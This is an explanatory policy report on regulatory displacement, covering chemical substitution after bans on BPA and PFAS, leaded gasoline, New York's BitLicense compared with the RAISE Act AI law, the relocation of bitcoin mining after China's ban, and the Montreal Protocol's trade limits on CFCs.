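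*Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* describes three ways a company can replace a banned chemical. The company can use another chemical in the same process, change the product's design or material, or change the system so that nobody needs what the chemical did. For example, a shop whose receipt paper contains a banned chemical could buy paper with a different coating, buy a printer that uses ink, or email its receipts.

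Switching to a close chemical relative is usually the cheapest response to a ban. Suppose a paper mill uses 100 tonnes a year of a coating chemical that a new rule bans. A close relative works in the same machines but costs €1 more per kilogram, or €100,000 a year. A safer kind of coating costs no more than the old one but needs a new €3 million production line. The mill would need 30 years to recover the cost of the line by avoiding the extra €100,000 a year, so it buys the relative.

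Officials usually need evidence of harm before they can restrict the relative as well. Gathering that evidence for bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics and receipts, took years and hundreds of test animals, and *The Dose Makes the Poison* points out that this gave companies time to bring dozens of replacements to market. Some replacements may also stay below Europe's one-tonne threshold for registration. (AI laws with compute thresholds could leave a similar gap for capable models trained with less compute.)

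Tight deadlines can make companies more likely to choose a poor substitute. *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* describes research by Dosunmu and colleagues, who found that time pressure leads companies to put compliance ahead of real innovation. But a longer deadline prolongs exposure to the chemical known to be harmful.

A replacement can be harmful even if it isn't closely related to the chemical it replaces. In the late 1990s, companies increasingly replaced solvents known or suspected to cause cancer with another solvent, 1-bromopropane. Reports of severe nerve damage among workers appeared within months, according to *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*.

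### Bisphenol A and its replacements

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard, clear plastic, the linings of food cans, and receipt paper that darkens when heated. BPA can mimic estrogen, a hormone that helps control reproduction and development. Regulators disagree about how dangerous it is at everyday levels. The EU's food safety authority cut the daily intake it considers safe by a factor of 20,000 in 2023, while the US Food and Drug Administration had long considered ordinary exposure from food safe.

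Regulation and worried customers both pushed manufacturers to replace BPA. The EU banned it in baby bottles in 2011 and limited it to 0.02% of the weight of receipt paper in 2020. Many companies then used bisphenol S (BPS) in the paper instead, according to *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data to Bisphenols, Phthalates, DINCH*. Some sellers had already advertised paper containing BPS as "BPA-free". The label had the same weakness as the EU rules, since it covered only BPA.

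*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies of BPS and bisphenol F (BPF), another common replacement for BPA. Seven of the studies included animals, and the rest used only cells or other laboratory tests. To compare potency, the review used studies that had tested a replacement and BPA in the same way, and divided the replacement's potency by BPA's. A result of 1 means the two are equally potent.

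BPF's estrogenic potency averaged 1.07, with results ranging from 0.10 to 4.83, and BPS's averaged 0.32. Both chemicals made the wombs of young rats grow, a standard sign of estrogenic activity, and zebrafish exposed to BPS laid fewer eggs. In one laboratory study, both replacements also raised levels of progesterone, another hormone, while BPA did not.

Rochester and Bolden concluded that both replacements, BPS and BPF, "are as hormonally active as BPA". That fits BPF but is generous for BPS, which averaged about a third of BPA's potency. They also warned that a chemical half as potent in a laboratory dish may not have half the effect in a living body.

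In a newer study, *An Integrated Approach Combining Regulatory Tests in tg(cyp19a1b:GFP) Zebrafish Embryos*, BPS was the only bisphenol tested that was less estrogenic than BPA. BPF was 2.45 times as estrogenic as BPA, and one lesser-known relative was 65 times as estrogenic. A company trying to avoid BPA could therefore have chosen a much more estrogenic substitute.

### What changed in people's bodies

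People are now exposed to all three chemicals. Rochester and Bolden cite a study of 100 American adults that found BPA in 95% of urine samples, BPS in 78% and BPF in 55%. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* cites a later American study in which the figures were 96%, 89% and 67%. These percentages include samples with only tiny traces, so they don't show how much of each chemical people absorbed.

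Measured levels of BPA and its substitute BPS are more encouraging. *Determining EDC exposure* reports that the typical level of BPA in women fell 57% over several rounds of a large US health survey, from 2.8 to 1.2 micrograms per gram of creatinine, a unit that adjusts for how diluted each urine sample was. BPS was 0.48 in one round and 0.53 in another, a difference small enough to be chance.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the benefit the substitution canceled. If BPS has 0.32 times BPA's potency, 0.53 micrograms of it is equivalent to about 0.17 micrograms of BPA. Adding that to the remaining 1.2 micrograms of BPA gives about 1.4, half the original level of 2.8. Even if BPS were as potent as BPA, the total would be about 1.7.

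This estimate leaves out BPF and every other replacement, and the body may process BPS differently from BPA. Still, it suggests that women's total exposure to estrogen-like bisphenols may have fallen, though by less than their exposure to BPA did. The substitution was regrettable because safer options might have achieved more, but people would not necessarily have been better off if manufacturers had kept using BPA.

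### From PFOA to GenX

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease. They break down extremely slowly because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong. Manufacturers used one of them, PFOA, to make nonstick coatings such as Teflon. PFOA stays in human blood for years, and researchers have linked it to kidney cancer and other diseases. In 2006, eight companies agreed with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to stop using it by 2015.

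DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a related chemical with a shorter molecule that leaves the body much faster. The EPA reviewed GenX and allowed production in 2009, on the condition that DuPont limit releases and do more tests. In 2017, people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water, which came from downstream of a factory that DuPont had passed to its spinoff Chemours. The switch from PFOA was only part of the cause, because another process at the site had been releasing GenX as a by-product since about 1980.

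The EPA has since reversed its view of which chemical is worse. In 2021 it set a safe daily dose for GenX of 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, mainly because of liver damage in animals. Its figure for PFOA was then 20, so GenX looked more dangerous. But in 2024 the agency cut the PFOA figure to 0.03, a hundredth of the figure for GenX. GenX now looks less harmful than PFOA at the same dose, though it is still toxic and lasts a very long time in the environment.

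### Restricting a whole family

The main remedy is to restrict a whole class of related chemicals, so that a manufacturer gains nothing by switching to a close substitute. Rochester and Bolden suggested judging chemicals by class for this reason. The EU has adopted a limited version for bisphenols in food packaging and is considering a much broader one for PFAS.

The packaging rule, adopted in December 2024, bans BPA in materials that touch food, with a few narrow exceptions. It also bans any other bisphenol that the EU has classified as a serious cause of cancer, genetic damage, reproductive harm or hormone disruption, unless a company gets specific authorization. Most single-use packaging had to comply by July 20, 2026, but some types, including certain cans, have until January 2028.

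The ban covered BPS from the start but not BPF, which lacked the required classification when the EU adopted the rule. It extends automatically to each newly classified bisphenol, without a new law. But someone must still produce the evidence for the classification, so an unstudied bisphenol can stay on the market. The EU could close this gap by restricting bisphenols more broadly. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* says the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has recommended restricting more than 30 of them.

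The EU has mostly regulated PFAS one chemical or small group at a time. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* page lists bans starting with PFOS in 2006, followed by PFOA in 2017 and several others. A further regulation adds a group of long-chain PFAS to the EU's list of persistent pollutants, according to Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques* (2026).

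The European Court of Auditors criticized this approach in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), which found that restricting a PFAS takes five years on average and often leads companies to switch to another one. The report counts more than 1,400 PFAS in production and use. Even if the EU could restrict 20 at a time, restricting 1,400 would take 350 years.

In 2023, five European countries therefore proposed restricting all uses of all PFAS, apart from listed exemptions. The proposal covers around 14,000 chemicals, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. ECHA's committee on risk supported an EU-wide restriction in March 2026, and its committee on costs and benefits adopted a final opinion on November 19. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the second committee also backs a restriction and that legislation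 should follow in early 2027.

The proposal's breadth helps prevent substitution, but it has also made the process slow. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* puts the length of the formal evaluation at almost five and a half years. The European Court of Auditors notes that the EU has started no other new PFAS restriction since the proposal. If governments reject or greatly weaken the proposal, the EU will have lost several years in which it could have acted on the worst chemicals individually. Some limits have come through other routes, including one on PFAS in food packaging that has applied since August 2026.

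### Safe and essential uses

Critics object that a class-wide rule treats very different chemicals as equally dangerous. PFAS include small molecules that dissolve in water and accumulate in blood, but also solid plastics whose molecules are too large to enter cells easily. Nobody has found a good replacement for PFAS in some uses, such as parts of the equipment that makes computer chips.

Supporters reply that a harmless finished product can still have a harmful life cycle. Factories that made Teflon, one of the solid plastics, released PFOA and GenX. Mistakes are also hard to undo because PFAS persist. If researchers discover in 20 years that a PFAS is toxic, most of what factories released in the meantime will still be in the environment.

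According to LexBlog, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee estimated that a restriction would cost €562.8 billion in the first year, or about €1,250 for each person in the EU. The study looked mainly at uses that are hard to replace, in fields such as aerospace and semiconductors, and recommended exemptions with no time limit. A restriction that exempted most of those uses should cost much less.

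The usual answer is to exempt essential uses. Under guidance that the European Commission published in 2024, a use must pass two tests to count as essential. It must be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and it must have no acceptable alternative. PFAS in ski wax would fail the first test. A PFAS part in a heart implant might pass both until someone develops a substitute. PFAS firefighting foam clearly serves safety, but it would often fail the second test because many fire services can use foam without fluorine.

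The abandoned revision of REACH might have made this test part of the law. Without that revision, ECHA's committees have weighed the PFAS proposal's costs, benefits and alternatives use by use. This takes a lot of information, and ECHA (2026) lists eight sectors, including printing and military equipment, that the committees didn't evaluate in detail.

Most of the current dispute is about how many exemptions to grant and for how long. Covington's *ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban* (2026) warns that the committees' recommendations would remove or shorten many of the exemptions first proposed, which could affect medicines and medical devices. Environmental groups want few exemptions, all with strict time limits, according to EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026).

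Companies have a reason to keep looking for a replacement if their exemption expires, but not if it is permanent. But if an exemption expires before any replacement works, a useful medical device could come off the market. In its draft opinion, the committee on costs and benefits recommended temporary exemptions for sectors that lack data, while officials assess each one, according to LexBlog. That seems a reasonable compromise if officials can extend an exemption when the search for a replacement has failed. The Commission says it will seek a ban in consumer goods, and in industrial uses where adequate alternatives exist, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission preparing stricter framework for forever chemicals or PFAS*.

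### Lead in gasoline

Some substitutions have greatly reduced harm. For decades, American refiners added lead compounds to gasoline to prevent engine knock, and cars spread the lead through the air. The EPA began reducing the amount in the 1970s, and leaded fuel for road vehicles became illegal in 1996. Average blood lead in American children aged one to five fell about 95%, from 15.2 micrograms per deciliter in the late 1970s to 0.83 in 2011–2016. Limits on lead in paint and the removal of lead from food cans also contributed, but in the early years the drop in blood lead closely tracked the decline in lead used in gasoline.

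MTBE, one of the additives that replaced lead in gasoline, leaked from fuel tanks and contaminated groundwater, and many states later banned it. But this was a much smaller problem than the brain damage lead had caused in children across the country.

The EPA's rule worked partly because it limited the grams of lead in each gallon, regardless of the compound, so refiners would have gained nothing by switching from one lead compound to another. Instead, they changed how they refined gasoline to reduce its need for additives, and used other additives to meet the remaining need.

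Choosing a substitute from outside the chemical family may also be better for bisphenols. *The Dose Makes the Poison* describes a laboratory ranking of BPA alternatives by Srebny and colleagues, who judged every alternative with the same bisphenol core to be a regrettable substitution. Only a few of these offered even a marginal improvement, while the alternatives without that core did better.

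## New York's licence for crypto firms

In 2015 New York became the first American state to require a special license for crypto businesses. The license was slow to get and valid only in New York, whereas Malta attracts crypto firms with a license that opens the whole EU market. Several exchanges stopped serving New York within weeks, and critics have cited the "BitLicense" ever since as a rule that drove an industry away. It did keep firms out, but some of them later failed, so New Yorkers also benefited from their absence.

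The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers, proposed the licence in July 2014. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, had collapsed five months earlier after losing about 850,000 bitcoins.

### What the license required

The New York State Department of Financial Services' final rule, *Virtual Currencies*, requires a firm to get a license if its business is to store, transmit, exchange or issue virtual currency and the activity involves New York or anyone located there. There is no minimum size. No license is needed to accept bitcoin as payment in a shop, buy it as an investment or write software. A firm can also avoid the license by getting a state banking or trust charter and the department's approval to deal in crypto.

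The application fee is $5,000, and the department keeps it even if it refuses the application. The applicant must supply fingerprints and an independent investigator's report for each senior manager and each person who owns at least 10% of the firm. Every employee with access to customers' money must give fingerprints too. The applicant must also submit financial statements, proof of tax compliance, and written policies on fraud, money laundering and computer security. The department has 90 days to decide from when it considers the application complete, and it can extend the deadline.

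Under the rule, the department decides how much capital each firm needs, based on its debts, its trading volume and how easily it could sell its assets. A licensed firm must hold the same type and amount of coins as it owes its customers, and may not lend those coins out. It must keep its records for at least seven years and let the department examine it at least once every two years. It also needs written approval before offering any materially new product.

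Firms must do more to prevent money laundering than check customers' identities. For example, a firm must notify the department within 24 hours if one person exchanges more than $10,000 of one cryptocurrency for another in a day and federal law doesn't already require a report.

Legal bills made applying for the licence much more expensive than the application fee alone. Roberts (2015), in *Behind the “exodus” of bitcoin startups from New York*, reports that Coinsetter, a small exchange, said it spent nearly $50,000 on its application, and that Bitstamp, a larger one, put its cost at about $100,000.

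New York has about 6% of the US population. A firm that earned $1 million a year nationwide might therefore earn $60,000 from New Yorkers, and would need 20 months of that revenue to pay for a $100,000 application. A firm a hundred times larger would need about a week.

### Who left, and what they left

ShapeShift, which let people swap one digital currency for another without an account, stopped serving New York in June 2015, days after the department released the final rule. Firms already doing business in the state had until early August to apply. Roberts names ten that left around the deadline, including the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex, and American Banker's *New York Is Losing Its Battle to Regulate Bitcoin* counts more than a dozen. By then 22 companies had applied, more than are known to have left. Most of the best-funded companies stayed, including Coinbase and Circle.

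Many of the firms in what news reports called an exodus had no offices in New York. Kraken, based in San Francisco, and Bitfinex, based in Hong Kong, blocked New York customers without moving any staff. Roberts says that some firms with headquarters in the state did move out, but doesn't identify them, so the number of jobs that left is unknown.

The rule gave firms a reason both to leave New York and to stop serving customers there, because only a firm that had done both was clearly free of it. A company that moved its office to New Jersey still needed the licence if it served New Yorkers. A company that gave up its New York customers but kept its Manhattan office probably needed it too, because its business would still involve New York.

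Most of the evidence on why firms left comes from their own announcements, and a departing company has an incentive to blame the regulator. Kraken said the whole New York exchange market wasn't worth the cost of complying, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex Cut Services in New York*. But Finance Magnates' *Bitfinex, Kraken Latest to Pull out of NY* notes that Kraken wasn't giving up much, since it didn't let Americans trade in dollars at the time. Even Coin Center, an advocacy group that saw the exits as proof of harm to innovation, acknowledged in *Startup exodus from New York highlights BitLicense’s threat to innovation* that the firms' stated reasons varied.

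The price of bitcoin had also fallen by about three quarters since late 2013, which left small firms in every state with little money for lawyers. None of these accounts compares New York with a similar state that had no license. Still, the rule was almost certainly the main cause, because so many firms withdrew from one state within a few weeks of its deadline.

### Five licenses in three years

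The department granted its first BitLicense to Circle in September 2015. Ripple followed in June 2016, Coinbase in January 2017 and the Japanese exchange bitFlyer that November. Genesis Global Trading, which had applied in August 2015, received its license in May 2018. *Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck* (Wieczner, 2018) reports that by June 2016 the department had received 26 applications, approved two and denied two. When Wieczner asked for newer figures two years later, the press office told her to file a freedom of information request.

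Some of the delay only created more paperwork. BitPay, a payments company, expected a decision in early 2018, but the financial quarter ended first and it had to resubmit its documents. MonetaGo, one of the first applicants, eventually realized that it didn't need a license, then took eight months to withdraw its application. Coinsource, which ran bitcoin ATMs, was still waiting after almost three years. Its lawyer told Wieczner that none of the individual requirements was unreasonable, but that "it can't be a three-year process". The lawyer thought the department needed more staff.

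More crypto firms were operating in New York than the few that had licences. A firm that was already operating there and applied by the deadline could continue unless the department rejected its application, but a new firm had to wait for approval before it could serve anyone. The delay therefore worked partly like the grandfathering of old chemicals in the United States, because it hindered newcomers more than existing firms.

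Wieczner calculated that, at five approvals every three years, the department would need until 2027 to clear an estimated 15 pending applications. The department then began approving firms faster. cryptonewz's *BitLicense Recipients* (2020) lists 25 approved firms by June 2020, of which six were trust companies and 19 had BitLicenses. The department had granted 14 of those BitLicenses in just over two years, including Coinsource's in November 2018. It was still authorizing firms in December 2026, when it approved the trading firm B2C2, according to EconoTimes' *New York License Expands B2C2’s Institutional Crypto Trading* (2026).

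Critics often pointed to Japan, which began licensing exchanges in April 2017 and had approved 16 by the start of 2018. But faster approval didn't guarantee safer exchanges. In September 2018 hackers stole about $60 million from Zaif, an exchange Japan had licensed the year before.

### The conditional license

On June 24, 2020, the department proposed an easier way to get a license. A new firm could get a conditional license if it worked with a company the department had already authorized, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. The partner would supply some of what the new firm lacked, such as secure storage for coins or staff who knew the rules. The department didn't need to change the law, because the 2015 rule already allowed it to license firms that didn't yet meet every requirement, for two years at a time and under closer supervision.

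PayPal received the first conditional license in October 2020, in partnership with Paxos, a New York trust company. PayPal was then worth more than $200 billion and could easily have paid for a full application, so its entry is weak evidence on whether the scheme helped startups. The scheme also made newcomers depend on established firms, which could charge for their help or refuse it.

Another change that day, which probably mattered more to firms that already had a license, let those with an approved policy for judging new coins add coins without asking the department about each one. Steptoe's *New York Publishes New Guidance and Proposed Changes to BitLicense* calls the whole package the most significant set of changes since 2015.

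Wyoming is known for welcoming crypto. In 2018 Kraken's chief executive said New Yorkers had missed out and advised them to set up a shell company there for $100, according to Wieczner. In October 2026 regulators in New York and Wyoming agreed to coordinate their oversight and speed up licensing, according to PYMNTS's *New York, Wyoming Coordinate Digital Asset Oversight as Regulators Seek Greater Alignment* (2026).

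### Did the license protect New Yorkers?

In 2015 a DFS spokesperson told Roberts that strong oversight would help ensure that customers' money "doesn’t fall into a black hole". Some later failures support this. Bitfinex told its New York customers to withdraw their bitcoin by August 15, 2015. A year later hackers stole almost 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange, and it cut every remaining customer's balance by 36%, though it eventually repaid them. FTX, which collapsed in 2022 after moving to the Bahamas, never had a BitLicense, and its separate American exchange didn't accept New Yorkers. FTX had secretly lent out its customers' money, which the New York rule forbids.

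FTX's absence from New York doesn't show that the department could tell a fraud from a sound business. If a slow licence keeps 30 exchanges out of the state and 3 of them fail, residents avoid 3 failures but lose the use of 27 sound exchanges. A complete ban would have the same result. Kraken, a sound exchange, refused to apply for the licence and kept paying its customers through the crisis of 2022.

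The licence also didn't stop unlicensed firms from finding customers in New York. Celsius, a crypto lender without a BitLicense, went bankrupt in July 2022, and the state's attorney general later said that more than 26,000 New Yorkers had invested in it.

Genesis is a harder case for the department because the department had licensed one company in the group, Genesis Global Trading. An unlicensed sister company, Genesis Global Capital, borrowed coins from the public, many of them through Gemini, an exchange that the department supervised under a trust charter. Gemini's customers had agreed to lend their coins for interest. The BitLicense rule's ban on lending customers' coins would not have prevented this, because it allows transfers that the customer has requested.

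Genesis Global Capital froze withdrawals in November 2022, days after FTX failed, and filed for bankruptcy two months later. According to the attorney general, the lending program had taken more than $1 billion from over 230,000 people, at least 29,000 of them New Yorkers. They waited about 18 months to get nearly all their coins back.

The lender that went bankrupt didn't have a BitLicense, so its collapse wasn't a failure of the licensing rule itself. But the rule lets the department examine a licensed firm's affiliates when it needs to judge the firm's own finances, so officials had some power to examine the lender before it froze withdrawals. In January 2024 the department fined Genesis Global Trading, the lender's licensed affiliate, $8 million for weak money-laundering controls and computer security, and the company gave up its license.

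The department later penalized three of the first five firms to get a BitLicense: Genesis, bitFlyer and Coinbase. Coinbase agreed to a $100 million settlement in January 2023, half of it a fine and half to be spent on compliance. At the end of 2021, almost five years after the department approved its license, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions. It had the required compliance program but too few people to run it, which is close to compliance theater. The department's power to inspect allowed it to eventually find the backlog and punish the company.

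The BitLicense probably protected some New Yorkers, mainly by keeping risky firms away. The evidence that it made licensed firms safer is weaker. New Yorkers also had fewer services to choose from for years, and the accounts of firms leaving the state don't put a value on that loss.

### The same department and the RAISE Act

DFS now also administers New York's AI law, the RAISE Act. The act's final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), assigns the work to the department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), although the attorney general brings the larger penalty cases. DIGIT's duties toward AI developers are much lighter than the department's duties toward crypto firms.

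| | BitLicense | RAISE Act registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Crypto businesses of any size | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before operating | Wait for approval | File a disclosure statement |
| People | Fingerprints and background reports | Names of main owners and three contacts |
| New products | Written approval in advance | A public report by the time of release |
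| Routine inspections | At least every two years | None |
| Cost of supervision | Charged to licensed firms under a 2022 law | Charged to large developers from the start |

These differences make a repeat of 2015 unlikely. The crypto firms complained mainly about the cost of applying and the wait for a decision, and a RAISE registration involves no such wait. Even if a filing cost $100,000, as Bitstamp's application did, that would be at most 0.02% of a large developer's revenue. The charge for supervision could be higher, but it should help the office avoid the staff shortage that applicants blamed for the BitLicense delays.

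The RAISE Act gives up some of the department's strongest powers in exchange. The department can refuse a licence to a crypto firm with dishonest owners, and it can set how much capital licensed firms must hold and inspect their books. DIGIT has no comparable powers over AI developers, so it would be less likely to discover a problem like Coinbase's backlog unless the developer reported it.

Registration could become more demanding over time. The department created the BitLicense by regulation, not by statute, as CryptoSlate notes. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT decide what else a disclosure statement must contain and consider further reporting requirements. But DIGIT can't reject a model, so turning the register into a license would probably take a new law.

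A bill introduced in May 2026, and listed as still in committee, would go part of the way by requiring the office to set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026). Developers now write those frameworks themselves, and the state can penalize them for violating their commitments but not for making weak ones.

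## Bitcoin mining after China's ban, and how the ozone treaty limited relocation

A crypto exchange can leave New York by blocking customers there, but a bitcoin miner has to move its machines to leave a country. Many Chinese miners did so after China banned mining in 2021, the clearest case of regulated computing hardware moving across borders. Others kept mining in China secretly, and the industry's electricity probably became dirtier. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer, could also have led factories to move to countries outside it, but they mostly stayed where they were.

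### Why miners can move

Bitcoin keeps its records in a shared ledger instead of relying on a bank or company. Computers compete to add each new block of transactions by guessing numbers, and the first to guess correctly wins new bitcoins and transaction fees. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) estimated that about 2.9 million specialized machines were competing in May 2021 and using 13 gigawatts of electricity. Electricity makes up most of a miner's running costs, and a correct guess earns the same reward wherever the machine is. Miners can therefore work anywhere with cheap power and an internet connection.

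A ban in one country also raises miners' earnings elsewhere. The Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty of mining so that someone wins a reward about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. If 40 of 100 identical machines shut down, the other 60 soon share the same total reward, so each earns two-thirds more.

Chinese miners were used to moving. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) describes how they trucked their machines each year from coal-powered Xinjiang to Sichuan, where the rainy season made hydropower cheap. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%.

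### Where the machines went

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a university research center, has the most widely used data on where mining takes place. By its figures, China's share of the network's computing power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, so the ban sped up a decline that had already begun. Inner Mongolia banned crypto mining in March 2021, and other provinces and the national government had done the same by the end of June. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the network lost 38% of its computing power in June. The CCAF's data showed no mining in China in July and August.

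Between April and August, the American share of mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. These increases exaggerate how much mining relocated, because the loss of China's 46% would have raised the American share to 31% even if no machines had moved.

Computing power is a better guide, and it also rose. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts American mining at 26 exahashes (quintillion guesses) a second in June 2021 and 71 in January 2022. Some of the growth came from new machines, so the figures don't show how many Chinese ones moved. The ban reduced the world's bitcoin mining for only about six months, and the whole network had almost regained its earlier size by December 2021.

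### Kazakhstan's power shortages

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a long border with China. Its electricity use usually grew by 1% or 2% a year but jumped by about 8% in 2021, and six regions had blackouts from October, according to DatacenterDynamics (2021). The grid operator began rationing power to the country's 50 registered miners, which used about 600 megawatts. Fortune (2021) reports a government estimate that illegal miners might be using up to twice that amount, for a total of up to 1,800 megawatts.

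Mining was only one cause of the rationing, which followed emergency shutdowns at three large coal plants that cut supply by more than 1,000 megawatts. Forkast quotes the grid operator as blaming both power plant failures and demand from miners. In January 2022 a blackout left southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan without power for about twelve hours. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* calls it the culmination of months of overconsumption. But the grid operator had canceled all planned supply to miners for that week, according to Qazaqgreen (2022), so any miners who contributed that day were probably operating illegally.

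Rationing also gave miners a reason not to register, since the operator could most easily cut off the companies on its list. An industry association argued that the government should pursue illegal miners instead of restricting firms that paid taxes, according to IntelliNews. Kazakhstan later raised taxes on mining and cracked down on unregistered farms. By mid-2026 the country had dropped out of the ten largest mining countries.

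### What an internet address can hide

Anyone can estimate the network's total computing power from how quickly miners find new blocks, but the network doesn't record where the miners are. Most miners join a pool, a group that combines its guesses and shares the rewards, and the pool sees each member's internet address. The CCAF built its map from country totals supplied by four pools, which together covered 37% to 44% of the network.

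A miner can disguise that address with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes internet traffic through another country. In August 2021 the map showed that Ireland and Germany together had more than 9% of the world's mining, although the CCAF knew of no large mining operations in either country.

The reported fall to zero in China was probably wrong for the same reason. In September 2021, China's reported share jumped from zero to 22.29%, or 30.47 exahashes a second. At the average speed implied by de Vries and colleagues' figures, that would have taken about 550,000 machines, more than anyone could have installed in a month. According to the CCAF, many miners had kept working behind foreign addresses and then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones.

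The pool data are more reliable in calmer periods. They put 44% of mining in China just before the crackdown, and de Vries and colleagues note that the network's computing power had fallen 45% by early July. The similarity suggests that the 44% estimate was roughly right and that most Chinese miners did switch off, at least for a few weeks.

The CCAF hasn't updated its map since January 2022, when China's share of mining was 21.11%. In 2024 it surveyed mining companies instead, and 75.4% of the activity they reported was in the United States. But American firms were the most willing to answer, and no data came from China, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The report also cites another estimate of 36% for the American share.

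The most recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which runs a mining pool and sells hardware and software to miners. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives the United States 36.7% of the network in mid-2026, Russia 17.2% and China 12.2%. Sales of mining machines also point to a Chinese revival. According to Spirkovski's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*, the manufacturer Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Miners can't disguise these sales with a VPN, though some of the machines may have gone abroad afterward.

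If Philpot's estimate is right, miners in China now use more computing power than before the ban, about 115 exahashes a second, up from about 70 in May 2021. They probably use less electricity, because newer machines are much more efficient. At the average efficiency in the CCAF's 2024 survey, 115 exahashes a second would need about 3.1 gigawatts, down from about 5.7 before the ban. Covert miners may run older machines, which would make the saving smaller. The ban has reduced China's share of mining and probably eased the load on its power grid, but it hasn't ended mining there.

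### Dirtier electricity

Inner Mongolia had given environmental reasons for its ban. Yet de Vries and colleagues estimated that the carbon intensity of mining's electricity rose 17% after the crackdown, from an average of 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 558 in August 2021. The share of renewable electricity fell from 41.6% to 25.1%. Miners had lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and those who moved to Kazakhstan used power from coal plants that were less efficient than China's.

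This estimate uses the CCAF's map for August 2021, one of the two months when China's share was supposedly zero. Suppose a fifth of all mining was still in China and the rest was where the map showed it. The hidden miners' electricity would have had to average only about 160 grams per kilowatt-hour to cancel out the increase. Coal power emits roughly 1,000 grams, so about 84% of their electricity would have had to come from hydropower. That share is possible in the rainy season but very high, so mining's electricity probably did become dirtier, by an uncertain amount.

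The change may not have lasted. In the CCAF's 2024 survey, renewables supplied 42.6% of miners' electricity, about the same as in 2020. But the survey had no data from China and probably too little from Russia, and both countries rely heavily on fossil fuels.

### A treaty against relocation

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet rays. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage whichever country it comes from, so moving a factory abroad would not have reduced the damage.

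In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to end almost all production and use by 1996 and poorer countries to do so by 2010.

The ozone treaty discouraged countries from staying outside it. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also had to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A company that moved its CFC plant to a non-member could therefore sell only to other non-members, and this market shrank each time a country joined. China's mining ban, by contrast, gave miners an incentive to relocate, since those who left could sell their bitcoins anywhere.

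Poorer countries objected that rich ones had caused most of the damage and now expected everyone to pay for expensive substitutes. In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of converting factories in poorer ones. If a refrigerator maker in India needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, the fund can cover it. The fund has approved more than $4 billion. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations now belongs.

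Nobody can say how much of this was due to the trade limits. Few large economies stayed outside the treaty long enough to be affected by them, and the fund gave poorer countries another reason to join. Alternatives to CFCs also became available quickly. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1988 to stop making them and expected to sell the replacements.

The treaty didn't entirely prevent displacement. Poorer countries had later deadlines, so their factories could still make CFCs legally after production had ended in the West. In the 1990s, smugglers brought CFCs into the United States, where millions of older cars still needed them for air conditioning.

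### The return of CFC-11

Treaty members report their own production and consumption, so a government could miss or hide an illegal factory. Scientists provide a separate check by measuring CFCs in the air at stations around the world.

Suppose the atmosphere contains 5 million tonnes of a gas, and natural processes destroy 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If nobody released any more, the total would fall by that amount. If it falls by only 40,000 tonnes, somebody must have released 60,000 tonnes that year.

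In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) made a more detailed version of this calculation for CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam. Its concentration had been falling steadily, but after 2012 the decline slowed by about half. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked CFC-11, but a sudden increase of this size was hard to explain without new production. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

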